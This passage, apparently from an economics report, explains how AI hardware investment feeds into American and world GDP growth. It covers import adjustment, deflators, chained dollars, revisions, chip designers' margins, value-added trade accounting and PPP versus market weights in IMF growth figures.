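Something similar may have happened in the third quarter of 2026. In Econbrowser's *U.S. GDP grows more in Q3* (2026), the economist James Hamilton writes that AI investment made a big contribution, but a "more modest" one net of imports. He says the main difference from the previous quarter was in inventories. The BEA's *GDP (Advance Estimate), 3rd Quarter 2026* (2026) lists wholesalers and manufacturers as the largest contributors to the inventory build-up. Kommersant links the quarter's rise in equipment imports to a 15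 percent tariff on polysilicon products, due on 4 December. The near-zero result for that quarter is too low if part of the new stock is AI hardware waiting for installation, but the inventory figures do not show how much of the stock is such hardware.

Averaging over a full year removes much of this problem, because most equipment that arrives in March is running by December. A single quarter's import-adjusted figure is much less reliable.

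### Adjusting for computer quality

Contributions to growth measure volume, so statisticians have to separate changes in price from changes in quantity. This is hard with computers because the product keeps improving. Suppose this year's server costs the same $40,000 as last year's but can do 25 percent more calculations. The price of a given amount of computing has fallen by 20 percent. A quality-adjusted deflator records that fall, so a company that spends $40,000 in both years has increased its real investment by 25 percent.

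Spending that stays level in dollars can therefore still add to growth if the equipment gets better. Spending can also rise without adding to growth if prices rise just as fast. Prices of computers and related equipment had been falling, but they rose at an annual rate of 13.1 percent in the third quarter of 2026, according to *Five Takeaways from the Third Quarter GDP Report* (Baker 2026). At that rate, a company would have to spend 13 percent more after a year to buy the same amount of computing. Company capex is measured in dollars, so in late 2026 its growth overstates the growth of real investment.

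In 2025, by contrast, almost all of the growth in American imports of computers and parts came from higher volume. Between the fourth quarters of 2024 and 2025, these imports rose by 93 percent in dollars and 90 percent in volume, according to FRED.

Deflators can also distort the import adjustment. Suppose a company spent 100 on imported servers last year and 110 this year. If the price index for investment falls by 5 percent while the index for imports stays flat, real investment rises by about 16 and real imports rise by 10. The accounts then show about 6 units of extra output that no one in the country produced. The subtraction is exact only when both indexes show the same price change for the servers.

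### Chained dollars

Statisticians used to calculate real GDP by valuing every year's output at the prices of one base year. This badly distorts the figures for computers, because modern servers look enormously expensive at old prices for computing power. The BEA now calculates real growth between each pair of neighboring periods using prices from both, links these growth rates in a chain, and expresses the result in "chained 2017 dollars".

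Chaining gives better growth rates, but the parts no longer add up to the total. The BEA's tables have a line called "Residual" for the mismatch, and in 2025 it was −$209 billion.

Economists who treat chained dollars as ordinary dollars miscalculate how much a category of investment contributes to GDP growth. American software investment rose by 85.4 billion chained dollars in 2025. Dividing that increase by the previous year's real GDP of 23,358 billion gives a contribution of 0.37 percentage points, but the correct figure is 0.26. For information processing equipment, the same calculation gives 0.49 points instead of 0.37. This error makes the two categories together appear to supply about 40 percent of American growth in 2025, while the official gross contributions add up to 30 percent.

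The shortcut fails because it values software at 2017 prices. By 2025, software cost about 12 percent less than in 2017, while prices in the whole economy had risen by 29 percent, so a chained dollar of software was worth about 88 cents in 2025 dollars and a chained dollar of GDP was worth $1.29. The BEA warns users against this calculation, particularly for products whose prices change quickly relative to others, and publishes a separate table of contributions. The share formula avoids the problem because it takes the share of GDP from actual spending.

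### Annual rates and revisions

American quarterly growth figures are usually annualized, which means they show how much GDP would grow in a year if it kept growing at the quarter's pace. The BEA's first estimate of 3.4 percent for the third quarter of 2026 means that the economy grew by 0.8 percent in those three months. Wiseman (2026), in *US economy grows at brisk 3.4% pace in third quarter*, reports that investment in information processing equipment grew at an annual rate of 37.4 percent. That is an increase of about 8 percent within the quarter.

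The BEA also annualizes the contributions to GDP growth in its tables. Econbrowser's charts use rates that are not annualized, so their bars show about a quarter of the BEA's figure for the same contribution.

The average of the four quarterly contributions also differs from the annual contribution. Information processing equipment contributed 0.89, 0.22, 0.17 and 0.66 percentage points in the quarters of 2025, an average of just under 0.5, but its contribution for the year was 0.37. The quarterly average roughly compares the end of 2025 with the end of 2024, while the annual figure compares the two whole years and so gives less weight to a surge late in the year. The IMF's world growth figure of 3.1 percent is annual, so a quarterly American contribution is not comparable with it.

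All of these numbers change after publication. The BEA first put growth in the fourth quarter of 2025 at 1.4 percent, then cut it to 0.7 percent, partly because a new survey showed less investment in software. A month later the figure was 0.5 percent, and after the annual update in September 2026 it was 0.2 percent (Brown, 2026, *U.S. economy grew at rapid 4.3% pace in third quarter*). If AI investment had contributed half a percentage point that quarter, its share of growth would have risen from about a third to more than 100 percent without any change in AI investment.

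Revisions to imports matter too. The BEA's *GDP (Third Estimate), Industries, Corporate Profits, State GDP, and State Personal Income* (2026) raised estimated growth in the first quarter of 2026 by half a percentage point, mainly because imports were lower than previously estimated. An economist who had already subtracted the old import figure would have had to redo the calculation.

The BEA's *GDP (Second Estimate) and Corporate Profits, 3rd Quarter 2026* (2026) raised estimated third-quarter growth from 3.4 to 4.3 percent, mainly because of higher investment and consumer spending. AI-related investment was part of the upward revision, but Econbrowser shows that imports of AI equipment were also revised up. AI's gross contribution to growth therefore rose more than its import-adjusted contribution.

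When the IMF's directors discussed the October WEO on 28 September, the official estimate of American growth in the second quarter was 1.5 percent, from the BEA's *GDP (Second Estimate) and Corporate Profits, 2nd Quarter 2026* (2026). Two days later the BEA raised the estimate to 2.2 percent.

### Chip designers without factories

The import adjustment assumes that everything inside an imported server is foreign production. This is often wrong for AI servers, because American companies design many of the chips. Nvidia, which has no chip factories, pays the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC to make its chips, then sells them for far more than they cost to make. Most of the difference, the designer's margin, pays Nvidia's engineers and provides its profit.

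Suppose an American designer pays a Taiwanese factory $8,000 for a chip and sells it for $30,000 to a server maker in Taiwan. The server maker adds $10,000 of parts and work and sells the server to an American cloud company for $40,000. The designer's $22,000 margin is American value added if the design work took place in the United States and the designer's American company owns the rights.

The chip never enters the United States on its own, so customs officers never see the designer's sale. National accountants should still record it as merchanting, the term in international statistical rules for buying goods abroad and reselling them abroad. The designer's country counts the sale minus the purchase, here $22,000, as a net export. American investment rises by $40,000, imports rise by $40,000 and exports rise by $22,000, so GDP rises by $22,000.

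An economist who subtracts imported servers from AI investment gets zero. This calculation leaves out the designer's margin, which the accounts record as an export. GDP is correct, but the estimate of AI's contribution to it is $22,000 too low.

Moving the server factory to the United States greatly changes the result. The designer imports the chip for $8,000 and sells it to an American server maker, which adds $10,000 of American parts and work.

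| | Server made in Taiwan | Server made in the United States |
|---|---|---|
| American investment | $40,000 | $40,000 |
| American imports | $40,000 | $8,000 |
| Designer's net export | $22,000 | $0 |
| Addition to American GDP | $22,000 | $32,000 |
| Investment minus imports | $0 | $32,000 |

The two cases actually differ by the $10,000 of assembly work and parts. But the import-adjusted figure changes by $32,000, because the designer's margin moves from exports, where the calculation leaves it out, to the domestic part of investment.

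An economist would correct the figure by adding back the American margin on chips in servers that American companies import. The margin on chips for data centers in other countries should stay out, since it is income from those countries' AI investment. Only the year-to-year rise in the margin would count towards growth. Separating the two margins would require data on the chip designer's sales by final destination, but a designer often knows only which server maker bought the chip.

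If the designer's subsidiary in Ireland owns the rights to the design, the $22,000 may count as Irish production, even if engineers in California did the work. The American parent then receives the profit as income from abroad, which is part of gross national product but not GDP. If the subsidiary pays the parent for using the design, the payment counts as an American export of services, under charges for the use of intellectual property. Lower figures for these charges, which cover all industries and not only chips, were one reason the BEA cut its estimate of growth in late 2025.

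If statisticians miss a merchanting sale altogether, GDP will be too low. They can look for such omissions by comparing GDP with gross domestic income, which adds up wages, profits and other incomes and should in principle give the same total. A designer's profits could appear there even if its sales abroad were missing from exports. In the second quarter of 2026, American gross domestic income grew by 2.6 percent and GDP by 2.2 percent, according to the BEA. This difference is only weak evidence of missing exports, because the two measures use different data and rarely match.

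In its March article on AI and growth, the IMF argues that GDP data overstate AI's immediate contribution by counting huge capital outlays, and understate its wider effect by missing productivity gains. The first claim applies to the gross contribution but not to GDP, which already excludes imported equipment. For a country that designs chips and has them made abroad, the import-adjusted contribution can be too low because it leaves out some of what the country earned.

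## How the IMF traced AI hardware trade and the income it creates abroad

When an American company buys a server from Taiwan, economists subtract the import to measure how much the purchase added to American growth. The money they subtract is income for the server's makers, who may work in several countries. The IMF's October World Economic Outlook covers the trade in AI hardware and the income that exports from Korea and Taiwan generate in other countries.

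De Soyres, Haag and colleagues (2026) report in *The Global Trade Effects of the AI Infrastructure Boom*, a note from the US Federal Reserve, that demand for data center components has supported world trade since early 2025 and raised exports from the main suppliers. Axios' *AI is creating economic winners, says IMF* (2026) reports that the top exporters of AI hardware, South Korea, Taiwan, Malaysia and Thailand, grew much faster in early 2026 than the IMF had forecast.

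### Choosing a list of AI products

The international customs codes, known as the Harmonized System, describe a product, not what the buyer will use it for. "Automatic data processing machines", for example, include both AI servers and school laptops.

A category's growth can be a better guide to AI hardware trade than its size. Automatic data processing machines, which include laptops and servers, accounted for about three-quarters of the 4 percent growth in American goods imports in 2025, according to *AI-driven trade boom masks broader slowdown*, an article from UNCTAD, the UN's trade and development body. In China, growth in the same category almost offset a net decline across all other imports, more than 5,000 products. American demand for laptops did not rise that much, so most of the American increase was probably servers.

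To measure AI trade as a whole, researchers have to decide which codes to include. A short list of servers and their parts leaves out networking gear and chips that cross borders separately, while a list long enough to include them also covers many goods unrelated to AI. The IMF's broad April list of technology exports, for example, includes batteries, television sets and hair dryers.

The October WEO uses a narrower term, "AI-related computing hardware". IANS's *AI boom splits world economy into winners, losers* (2026) and 中国证券报 report shares of this trade but not the product codes behind them, so it is unclear whether the term covers general-purpose chips, such as memory that could go into a phone or a car. In a speech on 7 October, Georgieva used a broader category, AI hardware and related technology products, which she said made up more than a tenth of world goods trade.

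The World Trade Organization's (WTO) category of "AI-enabling goods" includes raw materials as well as chips and finished equipment. Trade in these goods was worth $2.3 trillion in 2023, according to trendflows' online analysis *How the AI Build-Out Rewired Global Goods Trade in 2025*. That was also about a tenth of world goods trade, so the WTO's category may be closer to Georgieva's than to the WEO's.

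Most of that $2.3 trillion of trade in AI-enabling goods in 2023 can't have been AI investment, because Goldman Sachs puts all AI investment from 2022 to the end of 2026 at $1.8 trillion. Georgieva's figure is also too large to be mostly AI investment. World goods trade is worth roughly $25 trillion a year, so a tenth of it is about $2.5 trillion, while Goldman estimates worldwide AI investment in 2026 at $1 trillion, including buildings. Much of the difference probably comes from chips and other goods that AI companies never buy. Some of it comes from counting the same part more than once.

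### Parts that cross several borders

Suppose a Taiwanese company sells an American cloud company a $40,000 server that contains $4,000 of Korean memory chips. Customs records show a $4,000 shipment from Korea to Taiwan and a $40,000 shipment from Taiwan to the United States. Total trade is $44,000, but the only finished product is a $40,000 server. If the chips had first gone to Malaysia for testing, the total would be at least $48,000.

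Net trade removes this double counting. A country's net exports of AI hardware are its exports minus its imports. Here, Korea's net exports are $4,000 and Taiwan's are $36,000, which add up to the price of the server. The United States has net imports of $40,000.

The October WEO gives its main trade findings as shares of net trade. The table also includes the WEO's figure for data centers and Georgieva's figure for total trade.

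| Finding | Share | Period |
|---|---|---|
| United States and China, share of net imports of AI-related computing hardware | more than 75 percent | 2025 |
| Taiwan and Korea, share of net trade in AI-related computing hardware, as suppliers | 62 percent | not stated by IANS |
| United States and China, share of newly built data centers | 57 percent | since 2024 |
| AI hardware and related products, share of world goods trade | more than a tenth | speech of 7 October 2026 |

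The last figure is a share of all goods trade, so it probably counts parts each time they cross a border and does not measure AI's share of GDP.

The first and third rows both concern the United States and China, but the 75 percent is a share of hardware trade, while the 57 percent is a share of new data centers. IANS does not say whether the IMF counted buildings or measured their capacity. If it counted buildings, a small server hall had the same weight as a campus with hundreds of thousands of chips, so the two countries' share of the world's new AI computing power could be well above 57 percent.

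China's net imports may also include hardware that later leaves the country. Subtracting exports cancels out an imported part only if the list also includes the finished product that contains it. If the list covers general-purpose chips but not phones, a chip that arrives from Korea and leaves inside a phone counts as a Chinese import but not as an export.

Georgieva said on 7 October that China, the United States and India were net importers of AI hardware, 中国证券报 reported. Five days later, the Austrian magazine trend listed China, India and Thailand among its suppliers (trend.at, *IWF-Chefin*, 2026). Both can be true of China, which makes a great deal of AI hardware and buys even more. India is a less obvious supplier, and the WEO attributes India's growth to domestic demand and services.

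### Higher prices and higher volumes

Net trade in AI hardware has risen "exponentially" as a share of world GDP, according to the WEO, "with the change driven by price effects rather than volumes". If Korea sells the same number of identical memory chips at twice the price, its export revenue doubles but its real GDP does not rise.

Koreans still become richer, because Korea can now import more oil in exchange for the same chips. Economists call this an improvement in the terms of trade, the price of a country's exports relative to the price of its imports. It raises real income without raising production, although real GDP may grow later if people spend the extra income at home.

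The IMF expects Taiwan's real GDP to grow by 10.7 percent in 2026, after 8.8 percent in 2025. Growth that fast requires a large rise in production, so price effects alone can't explain what is happening there.

Part of the explanation may be that trade statistics often measure prices by dividing the value of a shipment by its weight or the number of items. If a new chip costs twice as much as the old one and does twice as many calculations, this method shows the price doubling and the volume staying the same. A quality-adjusted deflator would show a constant price and twice the volume. Some of the price effect in the WEO could therefore reflect better hardware, but some is probably actual inflation, since American computer prices were rising in 2026 even after adjustment for quality.

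### How value-added accounting works

Net trade shows where hardware comes from, but not who earns the money. A $30,000 American-designed chip, made in Taiwan for $8,000, again accounts for most of the server's price. In this example, the Taiwanese factory and the Korean memory maker also buy a total of $1,500 of materials from Japan.

| Producer | Sells for | Buys inputs worth | Value added |
|---|---|---|---|
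| Server maker, Taiwan | $40,000 | $34,000 | $6,000 |
| Chip designer, United States | $30,000 | $8,000 | $22,000 |
| Chip factory, Taiwan | $8,000 | $1,000 | $7,000 |
| Memory maker, Korea | $4,000 | $500 | $3,500 |
| Materials supplier, Japan | $1,500 | $0 | $1,500 |

The five sales add up to $83,500, but value added comes to $40,000, the price of the server. The two Taiwanese companies earn $13,000 of this, or about a third, although Taiwan supplies 90 percent of the net trade in hardware. The American designer earns more than half. These prices are invented, but they show why Taiwan and Korea can account for 62 percent of net trade without receiving 62 percent of the income.

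Apple's iPod, for example, left its Chinese factory at a price of $144, but less than 10 percent of that was value added in China. Most of the rest paid for imported parts, many of them from Japan, Korea and the United States.

Economists can't trace every server this way, so they use input-output tables, which record what industries buy from one another. An international table has a row and a column for each industry in each country. The row for Korean electronics shows who bought the industry's output, and the column shows what the industry bought to produce it. Subtracting those purchases from the industry's output gives its value added, apart from some taxes.

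### Countries B and C

Country A, the invented economy that raised its AI investment by 10, bought extra equipment worth 7 from abroad. All of it came from country B, which has a GDP of 200. To make the equipment, B bought inputs worth 3 from country C, which has a GDP of 800. C made those inputs without importing anything.

The calculation has four steps:

1. **Find the inputs per unit of output.** B's equipment makers bought 3 of inputs to produce 7 of equipment, so each unit of output needs about 0.43 of inputs from C.
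2. **Find the value added per unit of output.** B keeps the remaining 0.57 of each unit as wages, profits and other income. C keeps all of what it sells.
3. **Work back from the final sale.** A buys 7 from B, so C has to produce 3. C buys nothing from anyone else, so the chain ends there.
4. **Multiply each country's output by its value added per unit.** B produces 7 and earns 4. C produces 3 and earns 3.

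| | Country B | Country C |
|---|---|---|
| GDP last year | 200 | 800 |
| Extra sales | 7 | 3 |
| Extra inputs bought | 3 | 0 |
| Extra value added | 4 | 3 |
| Effect on GDP | +2.0 percent | about +0.4 percent |

Dividing B's extra exports by its GDP would give 3.5 percent, which is too high because it counts C's work as B's. Leaving out C would miss 3 of the 7 that A spent abroad.

A small exporter can gain more relative to its GDP than the country doing the investing. After the import adjustment, A's spending raised A's GDP by 0.3 percent and B's by 2.0 percent. This is one reason the boom can raise Taiwan's growth rate much more than America's.

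Exports, like investment, add to growth only while they keep rising. The IMF expects Taiwan's growth to slow from 10.7 percent in 2026 to 4.3 percent in 2027. A slowdown like that could happen even if hardware exports stayed at their new level or rose a little.

Real supply chains often contain loops. Suppose C uses B's chips to make its inputs, and these chips account for a sixth of the value of C's output. To produce 3, C buys 0.5 from B. B then needs about 0.2 of inputs from C to make those chips, and so on in ever smaller amounts. In total, B produces about 7.5 and C about 3.2. B's value added rises by 4.3 and C's by 2.7, which still add up to 7.

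A computer can add up all the rounds at once. Let $f$ be the list of final purchases from each industry, and let $A$ be the table of inputs needed per unit of output. The total output $x$ that each industry has to produce is

$$x = f + Af + A^2f + A^3f + \dots = (I - A)^{-1}f$$

The first term is the goods the final buyer receives, the second is the inputs for those goods, and the third is the inputs for those inputs. $I$ is the identity matrix, the matrix equivalent of the number 1. Multiplying each industry's output by its value added per unit then shows how much of the final price each country earns.

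### The IMF's chart for Korea and Taiwan

The WEO's explanation of why the world economy was resilient includes a chart of "Value-Added Spillovers" from Korean and Taiwanese technology exports. A spillover here is income that one country's exports create in another. In the invented example, B represents Korea or Taiwan, and the spillover is the 3 that C earns.

Neither IANS nor 中国证券报 gives results from the chart or names the input-output table used for it. The standard method would treat Korean and Taiwanese technology exports as the final purchases $f$ and trace them back to suppliers in other countries. It would then calculate the value added that each supplier country contributes to those exports, perhaps as a percentage of that country's GDP.

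That percentage is a level, so it doesn't show how much the exports added to growth. Suppose Korean and Taiwanese exports contain Malaysian value added worth 0.5 percent of Malaysia's GDP. If the exports grow by 40 percent in volume and everything else stays in proportion, they add 0.2 percentage points to Malaysian growth. Quoting the 0.5 percent as Malaysia's extra growth would make the effect look more than twice as large as it is.

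Economists have applied the same accounting to Asian electronics before. Kuroiwa (2014) used Asian input-output tables to study China's exports and found that measures of their technological sophistication were far too high. Much of the value in China's high-technology exports came from service companies and from advanced manufacturers in Japan, South Korea and Taiwan. The WEO's chart instead treats Korea and Taiwan as the exporters, and the aim is to identify their suppliers.

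A chart like this can't show everything that other countries earn from the boom. Malaysia and Thailand also export AI hardware directly to the United States, and that income would not appear as a spillover from Korean or Taiwanese exports. *A value-added analysis of trade in Taiwan and Korea's ICT industries* (Lin, Hsu and colleagues, 2016) examined the value added that Taiwan and Korea themselves earn from exporting information and communications technology.

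### Weaknesses of input-output estimates

Input-output tables take years to compile, so the tables economists use in 2026 probably describe supply chains from before much of the AI boom. Economists can apply the old proportions to new export figures, but this assumes that each industry still buys its inputs in the same proportions.

Rising prices can make that assumption quite wrong. In the server example, the Korean company sells $4,000 of memory and buys $500 of Japanese materials. If memory prices double and nothing else changes, the company sells the same chips for $8,000 and still pays $500 for materials, so its value added rises from $3,500 to $7,500. An estimate based on an old table would put the Japanese share at $1,000 and Korea's at only $7,000, overstating the spillover to Japan and understating Korea's income. If the WEO is right that prices drove the growth in AI trade, such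 errors could be common.

The tables also group many products together. An electronics industry might include AI memory, televisions and phones, which use different parts from different countries. Applying the industry's average to AI hardware could assign too much income to a country that makes phone screens and too little to one that makes cooling equipment. More detailed tables would help, but companies rarely report their purchases separately for each product they make.

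American chip designers' sales within Taiwan also complicate the estimates, because they do not appear in customs records. If the people who build the table rely on those records, they may count the designer's $22,000 margin as Taiwanese value added. The estimate of Taiwan's income would then be much too high, and the estimate of the spillover to the United States too low.

The usual calculation also leaves out factory equipment. When a Korean memory maker buys a Dutch machine that prints circuits onto chips, national accountants record the machine as investment rather than as an input used up in making chips, so it is not counted in the chips' supply chain. Economists would have to estimate the Dutch company's income from the sale separately, even if the sale was entirely due to the AI boom.

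Even a perfect table would show only where production takes place, not who receives the profits. Suppose a company from country A owns the equipment factories in B. Of the 4 in value added that B gained, 2 is wages and 2 is profit that goes to the owner in A. B's GDP rises by 2.0 percent, but its residents' income rises by only about 1 percent. The profit counts as income for A, although it is not part of A's GDP.

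Kim, Ni and colleagues (2026) studied such payments among Japanese companies in *Exchange Rate Transmission through Multinational Firms*. When the yen fell sharply in 2021–22, foreign subsidiaries more exposed to the exchange rate earned higher profits and paid more to their Japanese parents. In the paper's model, a weaker yen adds less to Japan's GDP and more to its income from abroad if companies serve foreign markets from factories abroad instead of exporting. The same accounting applies to a foreign-owned server factory in Thailand or Malaysia, though the paper is not about AI.

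### Georgieva's estimates for Asia

Georgieva's ranges for extra growth are 0.5 to 1 percentage point in advanced Asia and 0.2 to 0.8 points in emerging Asia. Earlier IMF work suggests that these are more likely to be estimates of what Asia could gain in productivity by using AI than estimates of this hardware income. Reuters and trend.at present them as effects of the AI boom, so readers could mistake them for hardware income.

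The closest match to Georgieva's figures is in *Asia's New Growth Challenge* (Srinivasan 2026), an article by the head of the IMF's Asia and Pacific department. Srinivasan estimates that Asia could grow 0.2 to 1 percentage point faster if AI and similar technologies make it more productive. Georgieva's two ranges together cover the same span. The article came out in September, about six weeks before she spoke in Bangkok.

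Srinivasan's range is for annual growth over the long term. He compares it with the effect of Asia's shrinking population, which he expects to subtract about 0.3 points a year from growth by 2050. Times of Oman's *AI could add up to 1 percentage point to Asia's growth annually* (2026) reports that he makes the favorable outcome conditional on the productivity gains being "fully realized". Business Today's *IMF Says AI Could Boost Asia Growth* (2026) reports that Georgieva had given a similar figure in March, when she said AI could add nearly 1 point a year to Asia's growth if countries made good use of its productivity gains.

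The setting in October also fits this reading. On the day she gave the ranges, Georgieva helped launch an IMF book about Asia and argued that AI could help make up for the region's aging workforce, according to AsiaOne's *Productivity gains from AI could help offset Asia's ageing population problem* (2026). The Chinese technology site TMTPost (钛媒体) reports her remarks slightly more fully in *IMF总裁格奥尔基耶娃：人工智能可使亚洲经济增长率提高0.5至1个百分点*. There she calls the demand and investment shock the "first wave" of AI's effects, then says AI can raise growth in Asia by the amounts in the two ranges. The ranges may therefore belong to a later wave, when companies use AI to produce more.

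*AI and Economic Divergence in Asia*, an IMF working paper by Che, Xin and Yoshida (2026), offers a possible reason for the lower range in emerging Asia. In its model, several generations live side by side in each economy, and economies trade with the rest of the world. Advanced economies that are ready for AI adopt it earlier and grow faster immediately. Poorer economies adopt it later and at first grow more slowly because capital becomes more expensive. The paper may be part of the staff work behind Georgieva's ranges, although its abstract does not contain them.

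The IMF's *Regional Economic Outlook* for Asia, published three days after her remarks, covers the current boom as well as the future. Gehrke (2026), in *IMF Regional Economic Outlook for Asia and Pacific*, lists AI infrastructure and technology trade among the forces that have helped the region cope with the energy shock. Morningstar's *Asia's Uneven Economic Resilience Faces Stress Tests, IMF Says* (2026) reports the IMF's warning that Asia should stop relying on such a narrow set of drivers. That reliance can put a region at risk long before AI makes its offices and factories more productive.

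Recent growth in Korea and Taiwan is another reason to doubt that the ranges describe hardware income. The IMF expects Korean growth to rise from 1.1 percent in 2025 to 3.3 percent in 2026 and says demand for semiconductors outweighs the damage from the war. That 2.2-point increase is more than twice the top of the range for advanced Asia, and Taiwan is growing much faster than Korea. This evidence is not conclusive, because an average for advanced Asia would also include Japan and Australia, where hardware exports matter less.

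If the ranges are about productivity, they compare Asia's long-term growth with and without the gains from using AI, so they don't measure how much chip and server sales added to Asia's growth in 2026. Nor are they evidence that AI investment kept global growth near 3 percent.

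## How country effects add up to a global figure

Every import is another country's export, so the two cancel out in the global total. The imported equipment that economists subtract from American investment adds to GDP in Taiwan, Korea and the other places that made it. AI investment's contribution to global growth can therefore be much larger than its import-adjusted contribution in the United States, even when the American figure is small.

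In the invented three-country example, country A invested an extra 10 in AI, of which it imported 7. This investment generated value added of 3 in A, 4 in B and 3 in C. World GDP was 2,000, so AI investment added 0.5 percentage points to world growth, but only 0.3 points to A's growth.

If A had imported all 10, its import-adjusted contribution would have been zero, but the world's would still have been 0.5 points. Chinn found that the United States came close to this in the third quarter of 2026, when AI investment and AI-related imports almost canceled. His result covers only American production, so the boom could still be adding to world growth.

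Adding A's gross investment of 10 to the 7 that B and C earned gives 17, which is too high because it counts the imported equipment twice. Counting only the import-adjusted investment of the countries that invest gives 3, which is too low because it leaves out what the suppliers earned.

In real statistics, exports and imports cancel less neatly. A server that leaves Taiwan in late December may count as a Taiwanese export in one year and an American import in the next. Price indexes are a bigger problem, because the IMF averages real growth rates and each country adjusts for inflation in its own way. Suppose B's statisticians attribute 2 of the extra 7 in exports to higher prices, while A's statisticians record the full 7 as a higher volume of imports. A still subtracts 7 but B adds only 5, so the world's measured gain falls from 10 to 8.

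### PPP and market weights

The IMF calculates world growth by weighting each country's growth rate by that country's share of world GDP. The shares depend on how economists compare output in different currencies.

Market-exchange-rate weights are based on each country's GDP converted into dollars at the going rate. If a haircut costs $30 in New York and the equivalent of $5 in Delhi, the New York haircut counts six times as much. Purchasing-power-parity (PPP) weights value both haircuts at the same price. Most countries have lower prices than the United States, so world output looks larger at PPP. The IMF put it at $118 trillion in 2025 at market exchange rates and 210 trillion "international dollars" at PPP, each of which buys what a dollar buys in the United States.

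The headline forecast uses PPP weights. According to the IMF's list of tables, the October WEO gives an overview of the forecast with those weights in Table 1.1 and at market exchange rates in Table 1.2. World growth is lower at market exchange rates, as the April edition illustrates.

| World growth (percent) | 2025 | 2026 | 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2026 forecast, PPP weights | 3.5 | 3.1 | 3.4 |
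| April 2026 forecast, PPP weights | 3.4 | 3.1 | 3.2 |
| April 2026 forecast, market weights | 2.9 | 2.6 | 2.6 |

The gap arises because poorer countries tend to grow faster and have larger weights at PPP than at market exchange rates. The IMF forecasts 7.0 percent growth in India in 2026, for example, compared with 2.3 percent in the United States, according to Xinhua. India produces about 8 percent of world output at PPP, so it adds nearly 0.6 percentage points to world growth, while the United States adds about 0.3. At market exchange rates, India's share is 3 to 4 percent, and the two contributions are roughly reversed.

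Advanced economies produce about 40 percent of world output at PPP and 60 percent at market exchange rates. Weighting the October forecasts for advanced and emerging economies by their shares at market exchange rates gives world growth of roughly 2.7 percent in 2026 and a little under 3 percent in 2027. These figures are approximate because the group averages themselves use PPP weights.

Georgieva's "around 3%" is therefore a PPP figure. At market exchange rates, world growth was already slightly below 3 percent in 2025, before the war.

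The weights also affect how much the global outlook improved between July and October. The IMF raised its 2026 forecast for advanced economies by 0.4 points and cut the one for emerging and developing economies by 0.1, according to a report from the Chinese state news agency, *IMF上调2026年世界经济增长预期至3.1%* (耿 and 刘, 2026). Together, these changes come to the published increase of 0.1 points with PPP weights, but about 0.2 with market weights.

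The American forecast stayed at 2.3 percent, so the upgrade came from other advanced economies. One was Korea, whose forecast rose from 2.6 to 3.3 percent on strong chip exports (정, 2026, *IMF, 올해 세계 성장률 3.1%로 상향⋯한국은 0.7%p ↑*). Korea makes up less than 2 percent of world output, so this increase of 0.7 percentage points adds only about 0.01 points to world growth.

### The example with PPP weights

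Countries A, B and C had GDPs of 1,000, 200 and 800 at market exchange rates, which gives them weights of 50, 10 and 40 percent. If prices are high in A and low in C, the three PPP weights could be 30, 8 and 62 percent.

| | A | B | C | World |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extra value added | 3 | 4 | 3 | 10 |
| Effect on the country's growth (points) | 0.3 | 2.0 | 0.375 | |
| Market weight (percent) | 50 | 10 | 40 | 100 |
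| Contribution to world growth, market weights (points) | 0.15 | 0.20 | 0.15 | 0.50 |
| PPP weight (percent) | 30 | 8 | 62 | 100 |
| Contribution to world growth, PPP weights (points) | 0.09 | 0.16 | 0.23 | 0.48 |

With PPP weights, the boom adds about 0.48 points to world growth, and imports and exports no longer cancel exactly. A subtracts 7 of imports, or 0.7 percent of its GDP, which takes 0.21 points off world growth at A's weight of 30 percent. B and C earn the same 7 from exports, but this adds 0.39 points at their weights.

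The mismatch arises because a unit of output counts differently under each set of weights. With market weights, one unit adds 0.05 points to world growth whichever country produces it. With PPP weights, a unit adds 0.03 points if produced in A, 0.04 in B and almost 0.08 in C.

The figures 0.48 and 0.50 are close only by coincidence in this example. With PPP weights, the boom would have added 0.30 points if A had made all the equipment itself, and 0.78 points if C had made all of it. Investment is 10 in every case, so on the IMF's headline measure, the contribution of AI investment to world growth depends partly on where the hardware is made.

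This makes PPP weights awkward for measuring a hardware boom. C has a large PPP weight because its rents and haircuts are cheap, but servers and chips sell for similar prices everywhere. PPP weights scale up C's electronics output along with its haircuts, which exaggerates how much hardware C produced. Market weights are better for following money from the buyer to the suppliers. PPP weights are still right for comparisons with the 3.1 percent headline figure, because the IMF used them to calculate it.

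A contribution can be expressed as a share of global growth only if both figures weight countries the same way. It is easy to make the mistake of treating a contribution of 0.5 points at market exchange rates as a sixth of the 3.1 percent growth measured at purchasing power parity (PPP).

### The IMF's figure for the United States

The IMF said in its annual report that AI-related investment would contribute about 0.5 percentage points to American growth in 2025, according to 界面. Economists convert this into a contribution to world growth by multiplying it by the American share of world GDP.

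American GDP was about $31 trillion in 2025. Dividing that by the IMF's world totals gives the United States a weight of 26 percent at market exchange rates and 15 percent at purchasing power parity (PPP). The American figure is the same in both calculations because the international dollar, the unit used for PPP, has the same purchasing power as a US dollar in the United States.

| | American weight | Contribution to world growth in 2025 | World growth in 2025 |
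|---|---|---|---|
| PPP | 15 percent | about 0.07 points | 3.5 percent |
| Market exchange rates | 26 percent | about 0.13 points | 2.9 percent |

Both contributions are small compared with total growth, and neither includes the effect of AI investment by other countries. They include the income of foreign suppliers only if the 0.5 points is a gross figure rather than an import-adjusted one, and 界面 does not report which it is.

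In January, the IMF estimated that technology investment had added around 0.3 percentage points to annualized American growth over the first three quarters of 2025, according to Prothom Alo's *IMF lifts 2026 global growth forecast but flags AI, trade risks*. If the 0.5-point figure were the same measure for the full year, the fourth quarter would have had to contribute about 1.1 points. That is hard to believe if the measure subtracts imports, since the IMF wrote in April that imports had offset the effect of technology spending on GDP in that quarter.

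The annual report's figure is therefore more likely to be gross, or to cover a wider range of spending than January's figure. A gross figure of 0.5 points would also be plausible because the official gross contributions of information processing equipment and software add up to 0.63 points for 2025, and some of that spending was unrelated to AI.

The IMF does sometimes adjust for imports. Its October explanation of American growth lists technology investment after deducting the large imported part, according to 后 (2026), in *IMF：全球经济增速较去年下调至3.1%，通胀风险重燃*, an article from the Chinese business news outlet Yicai. But that explanation covers the forecast for 2026 and 2027, so it doesn't settle how the annual report treated imports in 2025.

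If the 0.5 is gross, the 0.13 points at market rates already includes everything produced for American AI investment, including the work done in Taiwan and Korea, leaving only AI investment in other countries to add. Goldman Sachs estimates that somewhat more than half of the world's AI investment is in the United States. If investment elsewhere grew at the same pace, the global contribution in 2025 would have been a little over 0.2 points, out of world growth of 2.9 percent at market rates.

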